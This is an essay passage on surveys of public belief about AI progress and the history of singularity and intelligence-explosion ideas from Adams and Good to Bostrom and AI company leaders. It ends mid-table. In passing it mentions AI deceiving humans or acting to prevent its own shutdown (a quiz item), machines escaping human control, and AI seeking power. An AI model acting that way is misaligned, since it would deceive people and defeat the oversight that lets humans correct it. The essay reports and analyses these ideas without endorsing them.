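*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), by three sociologists at Umeå University, is the most detailed study outside the United States. The sociologists invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer online and sent a paper form to those who had not replied. They received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024, a rate of about 25 percent.

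Respondents said whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each of six developments. Those who answered "will" then chose a period, from less than one year to more than twenty. The table adds up the answers for the first ten years.

| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
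| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% |

Most Swedes therefore did not expect human-level machines or uncontrollable superintelligence ever to arrive. According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but the paper's figures do not support this. Of those who expected machines to do every job, only about a fifth chose more than twenty years, and nearly half chose ten years or less. Respondents disagreed mainly about whether such machines would ever come.

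More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. These answers can be consistent, because a machine might outthink everyone and still be unable to fix a roof. The phrase "all types of jobs" also prompts people to look for a job that no machine could do, while "superintelligent machines" reminds them of a familiar story from films. AI researchers also gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that their own wording may have made respondents more sceptical.

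The sociologists also predicted that knowledge of AI would not affect *whether* people expected these changes but might affect *when* they expected them. They found nearly the reverse. A statistical procedure sorted respondents by their answers into three groups. Optimists (47 percent) mostly expected benefits, ambivalents (42 percent) expected medical advances along with serious harm, and sceptics (11 percent) expected little of either. People who rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good had 2.78 times higher odds than others of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents were not significantly different.

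This is weak evidence about belief in a singularity. Only 11 percent of optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65 percent of ambivalents, yet knowledge did not distinguish the two groups. The analysis also left out the question about machines doing every job.

Knowledge had almost no relation to expected timing. Only one of six correlations was statistically significant. People who rated their knowledge higher expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, with a rank correlation of 0.14 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). That accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the dates. Even this result could be due to chance, because six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

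In American polling, the link between knowing about AI and expecting expert-level AI depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz about what AI can already do, and 86 percent of high scorers thought that people would develop expert-level AI, against 59 percent of low scorers. But when respondents rated their own knowledge, the figure was lower among those who called it advanced or expert (71 percent) than among those who claimed only a basic understanding (76 percent). Quiz scores also partly reflect a belief in powerful AI, because respondents scored points for saying that AI can already deceive humans or act to prevent its own shutdown.

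### Public and expert answers side by side

In 2018 the public expected human-level machines decades before researchers did, but by 2026 the public expected slower progress than experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel and members of the public the same questions. The public gave a median date of 2037 for when AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the experts gave 2030. On the scale where electricity is level 8, the public expected AI to reach an average of 7.25 by 2040, compared with 8.06 for the experts. The public's figure had barely changed since summer 2025.

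The dates people give probably depend more on the kind of question than on the year they were asked. People give early dates for a broad idea such as AI "as smart as a human", which some think already exists, and later dates for a specific task with a stated success rate. Researchers' dates moved much closer to the present between 2016 and 2024, but the surveys don't establish that the public became more sceptical. The Future of Life Institute's respondents were still giving very early dates in autumn 2025, only months before the Forecasting Research Institute found the public more cautious than experts.

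The Swedish answers can't be compared directly with researchers' forecasts, because the Swedes answered a yes-or-no question and the researchers gave probabilities. The researchers' combined forecast gives machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. The Swedish answers look more sceptical, but if every Swede had thought such machines 40 percent likely, all of them might still have ticked "will not".

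Public First came closest to asking about the consequences of superintelligence when it asked Americans what would follow if people developed a highly advanced superintelligent AI within thirty years. Dupont and colleagues report that only about 30 percent thought economic growth would be likely to accelerate radically, while 47 percent thought the AI would probably seek power for itself and 40 percent that it would try to destroy human civilisation. The median researcher in 2023 gave an 80 percent chance that human-level machines would dramatically speed up technological progress within thirty years. Economic growth and technological progress are different, but the public seems to associate superintelligence more with a hostile machine than with runaway progress, the core of the singularity idea.

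### How a poll can create an opinion

In Public First's 2024 poll, 44 percent of Americans said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. Only 32 percent were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Many people therefore first encounter the idea in the questionnaire and form an opinion on the spot. Even if that opinion is sincere, it is not evidence of what they assumed before the poll.

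Pollsters have to define unfamiliar terms, and a definition can imply a forecast. Before asking for a date, Bryson Gillette's poll told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working to develop" expert-level AI. Reading that several of the world's richest companies are building something gives people a reason to expect it soon. The text also described a dispute between supporters and critics over whether to develop such AI, but it did not mention the view that it might be impossible or decades away. The 49 percent figures are best read as what Americans say after a short briefing.

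*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, after telling them that some AI "can replace humans for many tasks" and work without human supervision. Because this general description came first, it would be hard to tell from the answers how many people already believed it.

People also tend to agree with statements in polls, especially when they have no firm view, a tendency survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. It may help explain why polling in October 2025 found majorities both expecting superhuman AI and saying that AI will never surpass human intelligence. In the Yahoo poll, 64 percent also thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. That is consistent with the 61 percent who doubted AI would ever surpass humans, but only if AI reaches the human level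 at everything and then stops improving.

This bias toward agreeing has limits. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5 percent of respondents agreed that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, but both can be true. Agreement was lower when the statements were direct opposites, with 45.4 percent saying that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9 percent saying worse. If respondents had agreed with everything, both figures would have been majorities. A good test of belief in a singularity would show half the sample the claim and the other half its denial, then check whether the two results are consistent.

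The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent that the pace was about right and 2 percent that it was too slow, while 16 percent chose "not sure", according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64 percent for "too fast", 27 percent for "about right" and 8 percent for "too slow", as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. Those three answers total 99 percent, so almost no one was recorded as unsure. Opinion may have shifted in the eight months between the polls, but the difference would also fit unsure people choosing "about right" or "too slow" when they can't say they are unsure. Concern about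 speed looks solid, since nearly the same share expressed it in both polls.

### What worry can and cannot show

In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. That headline presents a rating of risk as an emotion, and many readers will also take it for a prediction.

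Even a small chance of catastrophe can count as a serious risk, so the 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk did not necessarily expect one. Someone who gives human extinction a 5 percent chance, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, could reasonably call the risk "significant" while expecting that it won't happen. Only the 17 percent who were almost certain gave what amounts to a forecast.

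Even they are not necessarily forecasting a singularity. People could destroy themselves with AI-designed weapons without any machine becoming cleverer than a human. The Yahoo poll suggests that many Americans separate the two ideas. Its best-known result was that more than half of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day. But 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least one respondent in nine must have held both views. Conversely, a person who sees no risk from AI may still expect a superintelligence that is entirely friendly.

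Support for safeguards is also a poor measure of expectation, because people can want protection against events they don't expect. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried about people using AI to harm others, which doesn't require AI to escape human control.

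Survey questions about the pace of AI development concern the present. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast may mean that schools, employers or lawmakers cannot keep up, and may still expect progress to level off next year. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, but these people are unlikely to all share the same view of where it is going.

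In March 2026, 51 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent said slower. Public First had also found 51 percent saying faster two years earlier. These polls bear only indirectly on belief in a singularity, but people who took runaway progress for granted would have little reason to be surprised by its speed. So about half of the public had probably been expecting something slower.

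## How the idea moved from speculation to common assumption

The surveys go back only to 2016, when the idea of an intelligence explosion was already half a century old. The people who first wrote about it qualified their claims and admitted how little they knew. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil dropped most of those qualifications between 1983 and 2005. Some of their successors restored them around 2012, but the heads of AI companies have since dropped many of them again.

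### Adams, von Neumann and Good

The American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years before that. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He extended the acceleration back to the Stone Age and forward to 2000, by which time, he wrote, every American would "know how to control unlimited power".

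Adams called his law as definite as any in mechanics, but he also showed how loosely he had built it. He opened the chapter by warning that "images are not arguments". He had no figures for the eighteenth century, so he remarked that "theory may assume what it likes" and offered a doubling time of either fifty or twenty-five years. A passage quoted by Burich (1987) shows that he turned to physical force only after failing to find any order in the sequence of men, of time or of thought.

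In a 1909 essay, later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams calculated when human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. He supposed that history passes through phases, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The "mechanical" phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years and a final "ethereal" phase about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and four and a half years, and the limit would come in about 2025.

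Fisher and Severini count Adams as a forerunner of the singularity movement and report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but he thought it equally possible that the current of thought would "merely cease to flow", followed by a stationary period of indefinite length. He left it to physicists to find the right formula.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through one sentence in Ulam's (1958) memorial article, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam gave no date or mechanism, did not mention intelligent machines, and did not make clear which of the two men had used the word.

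Later writers usually attribute the remark to von Neumann himself, which gives it the authority of one of the century's great mathematicians. Ulam had a mixed view of his friend as a forecaster. He found most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct", but after the war von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once such a machine existed. He thought it only "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could get an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, and "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine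 within the twentieth century. He described all his conclusions as mainly his own opinions, and said that at that date they could be nothing else.

Good was unsure whether the machine would be a blessing. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but said he was uncertain whether the value was positive or negative. He thought the machine would be the last invention people ever had to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People, including sceptics, now often repeat the claim without the odds or the proviso. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an attack on predictions of superintelligence, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) says only that Good argued the machine would be the last invention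 humans need make.

Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but his guess about the design was much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from rewards and penalties and be good at language.

### How a forecast became inevitable

In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published what Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces a passage in which he states without qualification, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He added that the prospect already troubled science fiction writers because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to imagine. Good had devoted most of a long paper to how an ultraintelligent machine might work, but Vinge held that nobody could yet predict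 the technical route and that it was "not important", as Fisher and Severini note.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. They add less confidence than four independent routes would, because, as Vinge observed, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 30 percent chance of success. If all four were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If the first three succeed or fail together, they count as a single route, and the chance falls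 to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

In the same paper, Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument supports only one of the four claims behind an intelligence explosion, that people will build human-level AI if it is possible. Vinge was undecided about whether it is possible. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity would never happen. Yet later in the paper Vinge wrote, without the earlier condition, that he had shown the singularity to be "an inevitable consequence"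 of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology.

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong believers, who think the change inevitable, from weak ones, who think it likely, and they treat Vinge as the first of the strong believers. The second of his two statements fits that label, but much else he said does not. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that leaves some room for error. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he called his claim "very narrow" and began it with "if we ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans". In 2007 he gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Vinge was certain about how people would behave but not about what they could build. A single label for him hides that difference, so the distinction between strong and weak belief works better when applied to each of the four claims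 separately.

Vinge also predicted that the singularity would loom larger over human affairs as it came nearer, "till the notion becomes a commonplace". He considered the faster spread of radical ideas a symptom of its approach. Even for someone who accepts this forecast, the belief's popularity is very weak evidence that it is true, because the notion would also become a commonplace if people just repeated it to one another.

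Kurzweil, an inventor who had begun studying technology trends to help time his products, dropped the remaining conditions. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each technology eventually levels off, but its successors keep overall progress exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that growth would look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century, though it would still be mathematically finite. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs and called the last "The Universe Wakes Up".

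Kurzweil's scheme is much like that of Adams, who also extended one law of acceleration over all of history and used it to predict a date. But Adams presented his figures as convenient assumptions and allowed for a standstill, while Kurzweil presented his as measurements of a law. Kurzweil fits the description of a strong believer on all four claims. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an article in *The Futurist*, defined the singularity as "a future period" in which rapid technological change will irreversibly alter human life, so a reader who accepts the definition also accepts that the period is coming.

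### Members, money and meetings

While Vinge and Kurzweil were writing, a small movement formed around the idea. The extropians, named after the magazine *Extropy* (founded in 1988), wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Their email list brought together people who later became influential, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Members also used the list to share ideas. In February 2001, Molloy posted Kurzweil's entire summary of his coming book in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it disappeared from the internet. The summary opened by promising 40 trillion dollars to anyone who read and understood it, and another member admitted that this had hooked him. Not everyone interested in the idea accepted it. One contributor to the online collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* thought western civilisation might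 break apart before it achieved its aims.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for its early work. The institute at first hoped to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but it changed direction after Yudkowsky became convinced that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be fatal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". That aim requires only that an explosion be possible. The institute could now pay people to work full time on what to do about one without first settling how likely it was.

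The investor Peter Thiel became one of the institute's main donors. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where AI researchers and philosophers spoke to an audience that included investors and journalists. Researchers interested in human-level AI, an unfashionable subject at the time, could meet people there who were willing to fund work on it.

Singularity University brought the word "singularity" to a new audience of entrepreneurs and executives. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, opened it in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, with support from Google. Despite its name, it sold short courses on fast-moving technologies. Its students could pick up the word and come to expect exponential growth without examining the argument for an intelligence explosion. Vinge spoke there in 2012.

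None of these organisations persuaded the research community. In 2016, after ten years of summits, most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed still did not think the intelligence explosion argument was likely to be correct. The movement's influence came mainly through a few members and guests who later wrote books and started companies.

### What leading researchers thought in 2009

By 2008 the idea was well enough known to bother AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, then president of the scientific society AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. After months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in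 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". Panel members who had studied the question suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The chairs noted that non-experts felt an urgency that the field did not share, and mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name.

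The interim report is good evidence that many established researchers rejected the idea in 2009, although Horvitz chose the members and the chairs gave no vote or probabilities. Some members also wanted more research to define an "intelligence explosion" properly, so they can hardly have considered the matter closed. The report is much weaker as an argument, because Horvitz and Selman gave no reason why an explosion was unlikely. They came closest when they remarked that AI scientists found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing. By the standard applied here to believers, the panel presumed that there would be no singularity.

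Three years later, Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in a book of essays on the singularity. A comment printed with it made the opposite assumption, describing the singularity as an endeavour that more and more people would join, "mostly for happy reasons".

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman reported that five years after the panel, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that, after more than fifty years, machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had designed most planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it, and deep neural networks could now do that. Selman admitted that the field had not foreseen this, since many researchers had abandoned neural networks. He also pointed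 to commercial interest on a scale new to the field.

These researchers changed their minds because of results in their own laboratories, and anyone who attributes the belief to hype has to account for that. But better machine perception is mainly evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, not about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

### From "singularity" to "AGI" and "superintelligence"

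As researchers grew more open to human-level AI, parts of the movement stopped using the word "singularity". Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, avoided it because the public associated it with claims that he and his coauthor would not defend. He made three more modest claims: there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, there was a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that explosion could destroy everything people value. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after handing over the Singularity Summit to Singularity University.

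Two other terms, "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", took over. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the first in the 2000s to distinguish their goal from programs that do one thing well. That goal was a minority interest at the time. Fisher and Severini quote Goertzel as observing in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers remained "deeply skeptical" of optimism like Kurzweil's. "Superintelligence" became widely known through Bostrom's 2014 book of that name.

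The new vocabulary changed which claims people had to defend. Anyone who predicts a singularity is predicting a historical event and can expect to be asked why. AGI is a kind of machine, so a company can make it a goal and budget and hire for it. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 is also making only the first two of the four claims, that human-level AI is possible and that people will build it, and is not predicting an intelligence explosion. Yet many people who use the term learned it from writers who expected an explosion to follow, and they can take a prediction of AGI as a prediction of superintelligence even though no one has argued for the last two claims.

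Bostrom dropped much of the older idea, including the law of accelerating returns, the merger of people with machines, the cosmic destiny and Kurzweil's optimism. According to Fisher and Severini, he openly rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on polls of experts for his dates. He kept Good's intelligence explosion and the view that superintelligence might come soon after human-level machines. He also kept Vinge's fear that people could not confine a superintelligent machine, and made it the main subject of his book.

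Fisher and Severini treat Bostrom as the model of a weak believer, a label that fits him better than "strong" fits Vinge. In 2009 he named two conditions for a radical transformation: current trends in technology must continue, and superintelligence must be feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini nevertheless suspect that the polls brought back the assumption that a singularity is inevitable, because the researchers who answered them may have absorbed singularitarian ideas. They give reasons to think the samples were biased, but no evidence of where the respondents got their views.

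The structure of Bostrom's book may have done more to convince readers. The first four of its fifteen chapters cover how superintelligence might arise and how fast, and most of the other eleven cover what would follow if it did. That is a sensible way to study a danger, but it means readers spend most of the book on a scenario whose probability Bostrom discussed near the beginning. Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates all endorsed the book.

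### Into the laboratories

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit and through it met Thiel, who became one of the company's first large investors. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 and bought DeepMind in 2014. When Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, Thiel was among its backers. So at least two of the leading AI companies had founders or early investors who knew the singularity literature well. This helps explain why these companies aimed at AGI when most academic researchers did not, although most of the engineers they hired came from ordinary machine learning.

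The founders tended to be more certain than Bostrom. In a 2021 essay, which Fisher and Severini quote, Altman described technological progress as exponential and the coming change as "unstoppable". Suleyman, in a 2023 book, distanced himself from the singularity movement but treated exponential growth as beyond doubt. Fisher and Severini class both as strong believers. They add that Suleyman never settles on a cause, sometimes treating growth as simply a property of technology and sometimes attributing it to demand, costs or the incentives of company leaders.

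The word "singularity" came back into use in 2025. Musk declared in February that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, who quotes both, points out that an event horizon marks a point of no return. Vinge had compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole because nobody can see into it, whereas Altman used the black hole to mean that nobody can turn back. The image also suits a singularity without any visible break, since a person crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special.

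Good's forecast could be proved wrong at the end of 2000, and Vinge's can be proved wrong after 2030. Altman's statement that the takeoff has started is about the present, so it has no deadline and has to be judged by what AI is doing now. Klainerman grants that AI systems already improve parts of their own learning process, including algorithms used in training, but argues that this is still far from improvement that sustains itself without people.

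By 2026, a business leader could use the word "singularity" without apologising for it. That year, the Collisons, in a letter to Stripe's investors, and Clark, in a speech to the International Monetary Fund, described the singularity as already happening.

Governments took up the subject mostly through the newer terms. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded within two weeks. Fisher and Severini point out that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AGI would transform society at all. The change was still incomplete in 2024, when the policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Congress that people in policy debates often took talk of AGI for science fiction or marketing.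 That November a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, accused AI companies in public posts of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman reports that the posts drew more than 170 million views within days and that politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight. The politicians' alarm, like the public's, is poor evidence that they took a singularity for granted.

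## The arguments for a singularity and the evidence on each premise

The simplest explanation for the belief in a singularity is that people have looked at the arguments and found them convincing. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, may be an example. In September 2026 he put his name to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which presents preliminary evidence that such an explosion could happen. If such arguments are sound, much less of the belief needs to be explained by hype and money.

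The three main arguments for a singularity have different weaknesses. Chalmers reasons from philosophical premises, Kurzweil extends historical trends, and some economists and AI researchers model what happens when AI does the research that improves AI.

### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into three claims:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long.
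2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Each claim holds only "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Prinz (2012) points out that nobody now alive should expect to see superintelligence on that timetable.

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it faster. Neither argument depends on a particular technology. Chalmers admits that some part of the mind might not be mechanical, or that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck, but thinks neither is likely.

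Whether AI then goes beyond human level depends on how people built it. Chalmers's argument requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and emulating a brain more accurately would not produce a cleverer one. Machine learning, the method AI companies now use, is extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. This makes the step beyond human level more plausible today than it was in 2010. However, a system that learns from human examples may run short of useful ones when it outperforms the humans. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked.

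The claim about superintelligence is the weakest. It relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), their intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

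Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are right. Chalmers made the thesis plausible at most, and he named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

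Chalmers's argument could rest on a single ability such as programming, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers, so it does not require intelligence to be a single thing. But an explosion in programming ability would improve other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it, and Chalmers leaves that extent open. He finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

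In a piece for the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the clause about defeaters, writing that "absent defeaters" amounts to "absent anything that may get in the way". If so, the argument would be trivially true. Chalmers's paper avoids this by defining a defeater narrowly, as something that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have. Diminishing returns, unlike a war or a ban, don't count, because they would mean that the ability was never there. The conclusion is therefore substantive but conditional. A forecast would also need a probability that no defeater occurs. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will or deliberate prevention, but he gave no figure.

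### Extending the curve

Kurzweil's argument rests on trends in technology and needs no premises about minds. A single technology typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it reaches its limits. Computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, then to integrated circuits. Each S-curve started higher than the last, and together they formed an exponential curve, which Kurzweil expected to continue.

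Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, objected that the combined curve must eventually level off too. The difficulty is that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. In the standard equation for an S-curve,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

A is the quantity that grows and K is its ceiling. When A is 1 percent of K, it still grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate, so data up to that point give almost no information about K.

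The same difficulty affects Modis. In the mid-2000s he applied S-curves to the number of internet users and concluded that rapid growth was nearly over. About a billion people were online then, and more than five billion are now. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion and growing more slowly. A fitted curve describes past growth, so a forecaster has to know what causes the growth to know whether it will continue.

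*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), identifies three measurable factors behind AI's growth. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for one decade, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold a year. Together, these produce a roughly tenfold annual increase in what the report calls effective compute. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

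It is unlikely to continue that long, because spending alone would have to grow almost 10,000-fold. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving without that growth in spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these improvements would still cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. Today's AI capabilities would then become very cheap, but that would not make any AI more capable. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in compute will produce only linear growth in ability. The trend data do not show whether each step does take that much.

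An exponential trend also never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to size, dA/dt = kA. A quantity that doubles every two years is about a thousand times larger after twenty years, but it is still finite, as it is on every other date. For a quantity to become infinite on a finite date, its percentage growth rate must rise as it gets larger. In the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, A becomes infinite in finite time whenever p is greater than 1. With p = 2 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/k. Bostrom's book on superintelligence contains a model of this kind, in which intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

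According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kurzweil preferred an equation whose value grows faster than any exponential but always stays finite, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### When AI does the research

The third argument offers a causal explanation, which curve-fitting lacks. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress increases the number of researchers, and more researchers make more progress. But ideas also become harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

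Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed stock of computers. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the entire infinite series adds up to 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

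Economists express this with a single number, the *returns to research effort*, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If research is perfectly parallel, so that twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time, each doubling takes

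2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The factor is below 1 when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Doubling of software | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
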